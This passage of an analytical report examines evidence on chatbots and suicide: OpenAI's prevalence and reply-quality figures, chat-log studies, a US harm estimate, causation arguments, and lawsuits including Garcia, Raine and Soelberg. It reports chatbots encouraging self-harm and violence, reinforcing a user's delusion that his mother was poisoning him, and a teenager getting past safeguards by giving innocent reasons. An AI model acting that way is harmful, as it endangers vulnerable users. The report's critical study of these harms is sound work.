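| Weekly users showing signs | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Acceptable replies on hard tests, GPT-5 of August 2025 | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Acceptable replies on hard tests, GPT-5 of October 2025 | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Estimated fall in unacceptable replies in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
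| Fall in unacceptable replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it might not include someone who writes that everyone would be better off without them. The figure for messages is broader because it also includes hints and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

The software that finds these conversations makes mistakes. If 0.05% of users were planning suicide, and the software flagged all of them plus 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.15% of users, two-thirds of them wrongly. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, but its post gives no error rates for the software. OpenAI also warned that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly.

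A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are in danger over a year. The yearly figure would be 0.15% if the same people showed these signs every week, and 7.8% if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow that range by counting how many accounts its software flags at least once in a year.

The estimate is also more than a year old. In its February 2026 update, OpenAI described new tests but gave no new figure for users in danger. ChatGPT's audience has since grown to 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, and newer users may differ from earlier ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a much broader statistic from Anthropic, which estimated that 2.9% of Claude conversations were for purposes such as emotional support, advice and companionship. Most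 of those people were presumably in no danger.

Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations, and Adam Raine was allegedly spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. If ChatGPT has about 100 million underage users, as The Decoder reported, 2% of them would be two million.

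### Bad replies

In OpenAI's test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of unacceptable replies fell from 23% for the August version of GPT-5 to 9% for the October version. OpenAI says these rates don't represent ordinary use, because it chose test cases that were likely to produce bad replies.

The 9% failure rate came from the hard test, and a reply could fail that test for reasons other than omitting a helpline. Some journalists missed this. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that OpenAI trains its tools to direct people to crisis helplines, but wrongly added that OpenAI "admits this doesn't happen 9% of the time".

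OpenAI's estimate for real use is more relevant but less informative, because the company reported a 65% fall in unacceptable replies about suicide and self-harm without publishing the rate before or after. In October 2025, about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning. If each of them got only one reply, a fall from 10% to 3.5% would still leave 42,000 people a week with an unacceptable reply, while a fall from 1% to 0.35% would leave 4,200. OpenAI must have estimated both rates to calculate the fall, and it could publish them without revealing any conversations.

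Even those rates would depend on the grader. Clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so a good clinician might object to some replies that passed the company's automated tests.

Failures outside the chat, such as missed alerts to parents, are even harder to count. In August 2026, Common Sense Media said outsiders don't know how often ChatGPT's safety systems fail to send parents an alert. Its later tests found missed alerts, but results from about a dozen test accounts can't establish a rate for all families.

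### The logs of 19 users

Researchers can also count bad replies in real chat logs that people agree to share. Moore and colleagues studied 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they recruited volunteers through an online survey advertised publicly and by word of mouth. The Human Line Project supplied other logs with the users' consent, and journalists referred some participants. The researchers left out eight logs in languages other than English, files they couldn't easily read, and logs with no sign of delusions.

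The remaining logs contain 391,562 messages, almost a third of them from one person's account. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, flagged 81 user messages as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Two researchers read all 81 and confirmed 69. The true number is probably higher, because people use euphemisms that software misses and nobody read all the unflagged messages as carefully.

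The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of the 69 cases. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. With so few cases, the margin of error would run from about 5% to 20% if the 69 were independent, and it is wider because some of the messages came from the same people.

The replies to violent thoughts were worse. The researchers confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed a wish to harm others. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. One passage of the paper gives the encouragement rate as 17%, but this appears to be the discouragement rate, put there by mistake.

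The study can't show how often chatbots encourage self-harm among users in general, because the researchers looked for people whom chatbots had harmed. Suppose a million people tell a chatbot they are suicidal and it encourages 100 of them, a true rate of 0.01%. Researchers who recruit 20 people through a support group might find that the chatbot had encouraged ten of them, a rate of 50%. If the company then made the chatbot ten times safer, the support group would gain fewer members, but the rate among those members could stay at 50%, so a sample like this might not show the improvement.

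It is still strong evidence that these replies occur in real conversations, without a tester trying to elicit them. In these conversations, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the exchange continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already inclined to talk for hours may have been more likely to turn romantic.

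Moore and colleagues report that a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues reviewed psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Because the study used records of patients already in treatment rather than relying on volunteers, it also reaches people who would never join a support group or hire a lawyer. But a psychiatrist can record a patient's chatbot use only if it comes up, so 38 is a minimum for one health service. The notes also can't show how many other patients used a chatbot without harm, or with some benefit.

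### An estimate for the United States

Mengesha and colleagues found only a handful of individual cases in the incident databases. They also tried to estimate how many conversations US users had with chatbots to seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how many of those went badly.

They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18% were American. To include other chatbots, they scaled this up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI sites. This gave 34 million weekly US users at first, rising to 243 million by the end. They then assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, and that chatbots replied badly in 60% of those conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

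| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or non-discouraging reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a reply | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, a conversation in 2025 was a little over half as likely to go badly as one in 2024, but there were three times as many conversations, so the number that went badly rose by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues print the calculation for the change in the rate as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, although their answer of 0.55 is about right.

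The yearly totals don't show the sharp fall within 2025. If the number of users grew by the same amount each month, about four-fifths of that year's bad conversations took place before August. The monthly number fell from roughly 640,000 in July to 125,000 in December, close to its level in January 2024. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period. The study is therefore not evidence that harm was still growing at the end of 2025, though the fall itself depends on the assumed failure rates.

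Those failure rates are the weakest part of the estimate. Mengesha and colleagues derived them from OpenAI's results on difficult cases, which OpenAI had said don't represent average use. If the real rates were a tenth as high, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The percentage drop would be the same, which is why the researchers trust trends more than totals.

But the trend depends on the 60% failure rate used for the period when GPT-4o was the default model, and OpenAI's post gives no absolute score for GPT-4o. OpenAI's clinicians found 52% fewer unacceptable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. If that also held for the automated test, which the new model failed 9% of the time, GPT-4o would have failed about 19% of the time. The national rate would then have fallen only from 19% to about 15%, while the total more than doubled. The clinicians and the automated test graded different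 sets of replies, so 19% isn't a correction, but it is at least as easy to defend as 60%. Chatbots probably became safer per conversation in 2025, but how much safer is quite uncertain.

The estimate of 243 million users also looks too high. Pew found that 49% of US adults, about 130 million people, used chatbots in February 2026. Adding every teenager would still leave the total far below 243 million. Part of the gap must come from counting people who use several chatbots more than once. In a survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues, 72% of adults who had used chatbots for health information had used ChatGPT and 47% had used Gemini, so at least 19% had used both. The 18% US share is doubtful too. Backlinko, a marketing site, put ChatGPT's US users at 67.7 million when it had 700 million worldwide, a share of just under 10%.

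Other assumptions push the estimate in different directions:

- The 0.15% covers explicit planning or intent, but the researchers asked about everyone seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This makes the number of relevant conversations too low.
- They applied a figure from October 2025 to every week since January 2024, when fewer people used chatbots and perhaps for different things.
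- The 0.15% is a worldwide figure. More than half of ChatGPT's adult users mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI, and Americans may be more or less likely than others to discuss suicide with a chatbot.
- They counted each user once a week. Someone who had five separate conversations in a week counts as one, while a single conversation that lasts three weeks counts as three.

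They also assumed that people on other chatbots behave like ChatGPT's users and get similar replies. That is doubtful for a companion app, and there is no good evidence that it holds for Gemini. In RAND's test, Gemini answered high-risk questions about suicide far less often than ChatGPT did. Gemini had more than 750 million monthly users by February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The assumption will matter more in future estimates, because ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic fell from 71.8% to 56.4% in the year to September 2026, according to Similarweb figures published by Airefs, a marketing company.

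Mengesha and colleagues describe their confidence as medium. They assumed that the true number of bad conversations could be half or double their estimate in either year, and simulated the possible results. In 58.6% of the simulations, use grew while conversations became safer. In 9.8%, conversations became more dangerous. The rest were inconclusive. The results depend heavily on the figure for GPT-4o, so a factor of two seems optimistic.

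Even an accurate total would be a count of replies, so "four million harmful conversations" would not mean that four million people were harmed. Many users would have ignored the reply, closed the app or talked to a friend. Some may have had a reply whose only fault was omitting a helpline they already knew about.

### Deaths that would happen anyway

Some users of any very popular product will die by suicide, so counting deaths after conversations with a chatbot wouldn't show how often chatbots lead to harm. If ChatGPT had 850 million weekly users and 18% were American, it had 153 million US users. The annual US suicide rate has recently been about 14 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 21,000 of those users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect.

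Any reasonable set of inputs gives thousands of suicides a year among ChatGPT users, but the exact number varies. Pew's finding that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT implies about 118 million adult users and 16,500 suicides a year, while Backlinko's figure of 67.7 million users would imply about 9,500. The number also depends on users' age and sex, because suicide rates vary with both and ChatGPT's users are younger than the population as a whole.

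Many of these people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, since the count covers weekly users. Suppose one in ten of the 21,000 had told it about their suicidal thoughts. About 2,100 families a year could then find such a conversation on a relative's phone, even if ChatGPT had made no difference to any of the deaths. If it had answered one in 20 of those people badly, about 100 of the families would also find a bad reply. The 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, some of which don't involve a suicide, are well within the number that could arise even if ChatGPT had no effect on the suicide rate.

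This doesn't excuse the replies or show that chatbots are harmless. If ChatGPT increased suicides among its US users by 1%, about 210 more people would die each year, and the increase would probably not be noticeable in national statistics. The United States has about 48,000 suicides a year, or 14 per 100,000 people, and chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 220 in either direction. Changes in the economy, access to guns and how coroners classify deaths can move it further.

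ChatGPT could also prevent some suicides. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms among adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. ChatGPT wasn't designed for treatment, but the trial makes it plausible that some conversations with general assistants help. If ChatGPT prevented 300 suicides a year and contributed to 200, there would be fewer suicides overall, but the families of the 200 would still have a serious complaint.

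OpenAI can measure the net effect of its safeguards better than anyone else. It often releases features in stages, so for a while some users have a safeguard that others lack. If it chose at random which half of its 153 million US users got a new safeguard first, about 10,700 people in each half would die by suicide over a year, and a difference of more than about 290 deaths between the halves would be unlikely to be due to chance. The company would have to delay the safeguard for half of these users for a year and match accounts with death records, which would seriously intrude on their privacy. Either side in a lawsuit could also use the result as evidence.

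## Whether the chatbot caused the harm, and what courts have decided

A randomised comparison could measure a chatbot's effect on millions of users, but a jury has to decide whether it contributed to one death. In an American civil case, the family must usually show that the chatbot more likely than not did so. Juries in California ask whether the defendant's conduct or product was a "substantial factor" in the harm. It needn't be the only cause, but it generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

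### The causal argument

Most of the families who have sued make some version of this argument:

1. The chatbot produced harmful replies.
2. The person relied on them.
3. Without them, the harm would probably not have happened, or not when it did.
4. A safer design was available and would have prevented the harm.
5. So the company's choice of design was a cause of the harm.

Companies seldom deny that the chatbot wrote the replies. Their better defense is that the user misused the product to get them. Adam Raine obtained some answers by giving ChatGPT an innocent reason for asking, and OpenAI says he broke its terms. But under product law, manufacturers have long been expected to plan for foreseeable misuse, such as people standing on chairs, and it is easy to foresee that a suicidal teenager might give an innocent reason for asking. The defense would be stronger against someone who had spent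 weeks defeating the safeguards.

Reliance is harder to prove. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT referred Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company can ask why a few harmful replies would have affected him so much when all those referrals affected him so little. One answer is that following a referral is difficult, because a person has to tell a stranger or a parent about what they are most ashamed of, whereas accepting a technical answer they already want takes no effort. People also tend to accept advice that fits what they already think.

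It is easier to show that someone relied on a chatbot's practical help than on its encouragement. A coroner can sometimes match a death to a set of instructions, but no physical evidence can show that someone acted on a sentence praising death. Bowen Wan's log shows that she asked ChatGPT about reducing her medicine, cut down, and described the effects. Sam Nelson's log is weaker evidence of reliance, because ChatGPT told him to take the sedative only if he hadn't been drinking, and he had.

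Earlier illness is the strongest objection to the claim that the person would otherwise have lived. Adam had written that he'd had suicidal thoughts since he was about 11. Thousands of ChatGPT's American users would also die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone. The families can reply that a long illness doesn't explain why someone died on a particular night. Suicidal crises often pass, and about nine in ten people who survive an attempt don't later die by suicide. Under American law, a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the whole injury, but a family can rely on that rule only after showing that the defendant caused some injury.

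### Suicide contagion and information about methods

Companies also argue that the person could have found the same information elsewhere. Research on newspapers and books gives each side something to use.

In a 2020 paper in the medical journal *BMJ*, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled studies of media reports on suicide. Suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media covered a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. This is good evidence that words can contribute to suicides, even when nobody has urged the reader to act.

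It is much weaker evidence about any one death. If exposure multiplies the risk by R, it accounts for roughly (R − 1)/R of the deaths among exposed people. A 13% increase in risk gives 12%, and a 30% increase gives 23%. The share passes 50%, the usual standard in a civil case, only when exposure more than doubles the risk. The true share could be higher, because the formula leaves out deaths that would have happened anyway but that exposure made happen sooner. Months of private conversation are a far larger exposure than a news story, but nobody has measured R for a chatbot. A family therefore has to rely on the details of its own case, such as a chat log that shows a change of mind minutes after a reply.

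Peter Marzuk and colleagues studied the effect of information about methods more directly in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. After a best-selling book described ways to die by suicide, deaths in New York City by one of the methods it recommended rose from 8 to 33 in a year, while the city's total number of suicides hardly changed. This suggests that most of these people would have died by suicide in some other way, which fits the companies' argument. However, the city had several hundred suicides a year, and ordinary variation in that total could easily hide 25 additional deaths.

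Studies of physical access to suicide methods support the families' argument. When countries have made a common method harder to obtain, total suicides have often fallen, which means that many people didn't switch to another. An obstacle can therefore save a life even when other methods exist. A chatbot that solves a practical problem for someone planning suicide removes an obstacle, though information is easier to find elsewhere than a physical object.

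### Evidence that chatbots help

Conversations with chatbots may also prevent suicides. The best-known evidence is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), in which Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, said the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. They were not asked about this directly, so more students may have had the same experience.

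The survey had no comparison group, so some of the 30 might have recovered just as well by talking to a friend or waiting until morning. It also covered only current users, so it missed anyone who had died or had left after a bad experience. The students were adults who used an older Replika that ran partly on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how Character.AI affects a 14-year-old.

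Still, it would be inconsistent to dismiss the 30 students and believe every family. A student who says Replika kept her alive and a mother who says her son would be alive without ChatGPT are both making claims about what would have happened otherwise, which neither could observe. The mother may have a chat log to support her claim, while Maples and colleagues had only the students' own accounts. The randomised trial of a therapy chatbot is better evidence of benefit, but it tested a product built for treatment.

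John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, thinks courts will overlook such benefits. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he argues against strict liability, under which a company can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took care. He warns that strict liability could discourage systems that are "on net, vastly beneficial" because their benefits are less visible than the harm. He is right that the benefits are less visible in court, since users who felt better after talking to a chatbot don't appear there as the families of people who died do.

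But strict liability for a design still requires a defect, and California juries can weigh the design's benefits against its risks. They can compare ChatGPT as it was with a version that had one more safeguard, which is more useful than comparing it with no ChatGPT at all. If adding the safeguard would have kept nearly all the benefits, those benefits are a poor reason for leaving out the safeguard.

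### Was a safer design available?

Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The comparison is partly persuasive because it suggests that OpenAI could stop a conversation when it wanted to. But recognising a request for song lyrics is much easier than recognising a crisis, and mistakenly refusing to provide lyrics does less harm than mistakenly refusing to continue a conversation with someone who may be in crisis.

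A more general objection is that the way language models work makes a design defect hard to prove. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that plaintiffs in design cases normally point to a feasible alternative design, which is difficult when no particular line of code produced the reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another.

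That makes a bad reply hard to explain, but engineers can still make bad replies less common. They can compare two versions of a model on the same thousand conversations without knowing why either one gave the replies it did. They can also add safeguards outside the model, such as a filter, a limit on session length or a ban on minors. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update to GPT-5, released two months after the previous version, cut unacceptable replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%.

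A family must still show that the better design would have prevented the harm in its own case. An update that removes 65% of bad replies might still have let through the reply at issue. If ChatGPT had ended one of Adam's conversations, he could have opened another. The argument is easier to make when the missing safeguard would have brought in a person, for example by alerting a parent, because preventing the harm then doesn't require every later reply to be safe.

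### What each legal stage proves

| Stage | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | What the plaintiff alleges | Raine, August 2025 |
| Ruling that the case may proceed | The allegations could support a claim if they are true | Garcia, May 2025 |
| Evidence exchange | What the documents and witnesses contain, though often only the parties see it | Garcia, after May 2025 |
| Settlement | The parties agreed to end the case | Garcia, January 2026 |
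| Verdict | A jury weighed both sides' evidence and decided the disputed facts, subject to appeal | None known in these cases as of early December 2026 |

When a judge rules that a case may proceed, the judge has refused the company's request to end it but hasn't yet heard any witnesses. Journalists often report such a ruling as a defeat for the company, and in a sense it is, but the company can still win at trial.

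### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son Sewell Setzer has gone through every stage except trial and verdict. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of it to proceed. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) takes Garcia's allegations as true, as the rules require at that stage, so its account of Sewell's addiction to the app is Garcia's allegation, not a court finding.

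Character Technologies' main defence was the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech.

Conway's reasons were fairly narrow. The First Amendment protects video games because they communicate ideas. The company had compared its characters to video game characters, and she wanted it to explain how the two were alike. She also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a platform makes any expressive choice of its own when it lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful. MLex reported that the company could raise the First Amendment question again with evidence.

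Free-speech advocates criticized the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a group that defends free expression, calls the analysis "cursory". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an article from a conservative think tank, calls the possibility that chatbot replies aren't speech surprising and unfortunate. Their objection is reasonable when applied to the words themselves, because the First Amendment would protect a novel containing the same lines, and a reader's interest in them hardly depends on what wrote them. But treating the replies as speech wouldn't defeat a complaint that the app didn't check ages.

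Conway made a similar distinction when the company argued that Character.AI was a service, to which strict product liability doesn't apply. She treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms. Her ruling excluded claims about ideas and expressions because courts don't usually treat those as products. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

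That link would have been difficult to prove at trial. According to Garcia's complaint, the app was rated suitable for children 12 and over until August 2024. Sewell was 14, so an age check alone would not have kept him out. Garcia would have had to show that the company should have excluded 14-year-olds or given them a safer version. The human mannerisms are a more plausible cause of the harm, because they could explain why he became so attached.

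The judge also had to decide whether the company owed Sewell any duty. In Florida, a defendant is not normally responsible for another person's suicide unless it had custody of them, as a hospital does. Conway found that the company did not have custody of Sewell. She allowed the negligence claim because, on Garcia's account, releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She also allowed a claim that the company had failed to warn users, which rests on Garcia's statement that she would have stopped Sewell from using the app if she had known the dangers.

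Google also remained a defendant. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing power for Character.AI and that its researchers had warned of the risks of such models.

Conway dismissed one claim, for intentionally causing Garcia emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the chatbot's messages went to Sewell rather than his mother. Because a chatbot can't make physical contact, this kind of claim looks unpromising for most families in Florida.

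In July 2025 the court refused to let the company appeal early, according to National Law Review. The exchange of evidence produced messages that the public had not seen. That September, Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that Sewell had made further statements in the minutes before his death (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). Her lawyers had read them, but she had not been allowed to because the company claimed they were trade secrets. It is hard to see how his messages would show competitors how the model works, which a company may have good reason to hide.

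In a January 7, 2026 filing, Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google before the court resolved the questions of speech and causation. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The filings did not disclose the terms, which judges still had to approve, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026).

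The settlements can't be taken as an admission. A company might pay because it expects to lose, because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, or because it doesn't want an appeal court to rule that its chatbot's output isn't speech. A family might accept because a trial would mean years of argument about a dead child's mental health. Without the terms, outsiders can't tell which reasons mattered most. Conway's ruling is still useful to other plaintiffs, but judges in California don't have to follow it.

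### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The largest group of cases is the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to bring together 12 suits from several California counties. These included suits over the deaths of Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking, Austin Gordon and Suzanne Adams. Some of the other plaintiffs survived and are suing over psychological harm.

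OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and the bank that represents Adams's estate opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's order. Raine and the bank may have feared delay. The order paused all 12 cases and blocked further challenges to the complaints until a judge was in place to run the cases.

Coordination makes sense for questions that the cases share, such as what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o before releasing it. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to examine terabytes of company data, and coordination lets them do that once instead of 33 times. But it can't settle causation for every plaintiff. One jury might find that GPT-4o was defective and contributed to Shamblin's death, while another might agree that it was defective but decide that Adam Raine would have died anyway. A finding about GPT-4o would also be of limited use to Mathias Habib's family, because his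 most disturbing conversations took place after OpenAI withdrew that model from ChatGPT.

The proceeding had about two dozen suits in July, when the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). It now has 33, though publicity may account for some of the increase.

The court has yet to settle the main legal questions. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service", the same argument Character Technologies made in Florida. National Law Review expects AI companies to invoke Section 230 as well, a federal law that protects online services from claims over content that other people publish. This seems a weak defence for a chatbot like ChatGPT, which generates its replies itself.

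Swift reported that the litigation could last for years. There was still no public trial date in early December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described the families as learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. In large coordinated proceedings, judges often try a few representative cases first, and the results tend to shape settlements in the rest. The choice of cases will matter because a death with a complete chat log and no history of illness would test the argument that the chatbot caused the harm very differently from one with a long psychiatric record.

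The federal suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting are separate from this proceeding.

### Two suits over the Soelberg deaths

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself, and the deaths have led to two cases. The bank's suit over Adams's death is part of the San Francisco proceeding. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT also caused his suicide.

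The federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused on April 13, 2026 to dismiss the estate's case or pause it while the state case went ahead, as OpenAI had asked, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled only on whether one court should wait for the other, so the decision is not evidence that ChatGPT caused either death.

On causation, Seeborg wrote that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his example about the duty to warn, in which OpenAI might have known that its chatbot could worsen a user's risk of suicide without knowing that it could make him dangerous to others, or the reverse.

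The estate alleges that neither death would have happened without Soelberg's "relationship" with ChatGPT. His killing of his mother is more directly connected to the chats, which had supported his belief that she was trying to poison him. His suicide could have resulted from the same delusions or from realising what he had just done. If he killed himself because of that realisation, ChatGPT could have been a cause of his suicide only through its part in the killing.

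His earlier drinking and suicide threats also affect the cases differently. The threats suggest he might have died by suicide without ChatGPT, but they are much weaker evidence that he would have killed his mother.

### Lawsuits by governments

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with eight coordinated suits, and Oregon sued in November. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October suits have the same lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they are not eight independent assessments of the evidence.

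The October suits mainly challenge OpenAI's marketing. The states allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, while its products were harmful. They cite its age ratings, its unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and warnings from whistleblowers. They also allege that some safeguards are easy to bypass, which testers can check before anyone is hurt. The states use individual incidents involving suicide, violence, delusions and medical advice as examples of the danger.

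Other parts of the suits have little to do with harmful replies. The states accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. The complaints also mention poor tax advice.

This approach avoids most of the causal argument. Under consumer-protection law, a state generally has to show that a company's claims were misleading, not that its product caused a particular death. If Iowa showed that OpenAI had told parents ChatGPT was safe for 13-year-olds while knowing that its safeguards often failed, the company could owe penalties even if no child in Iowa had come to harm. That makes the states' cases easier to win than the families', but a win would add little evidence on whether ChatGPT causes suicides.

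The states have used similar claims against social media companies. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that a settlement with Meta in August encouraged them to take action against OpenAI. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI also concerns the product in general rather than one child's case.

British Columbia's suit is different because it arises from one attack, the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026. To show that OpenAI's decision not to call the police in June 2025 led to the deaths, the province would presumably have to persuade a court that a call would have prevented the shooting.
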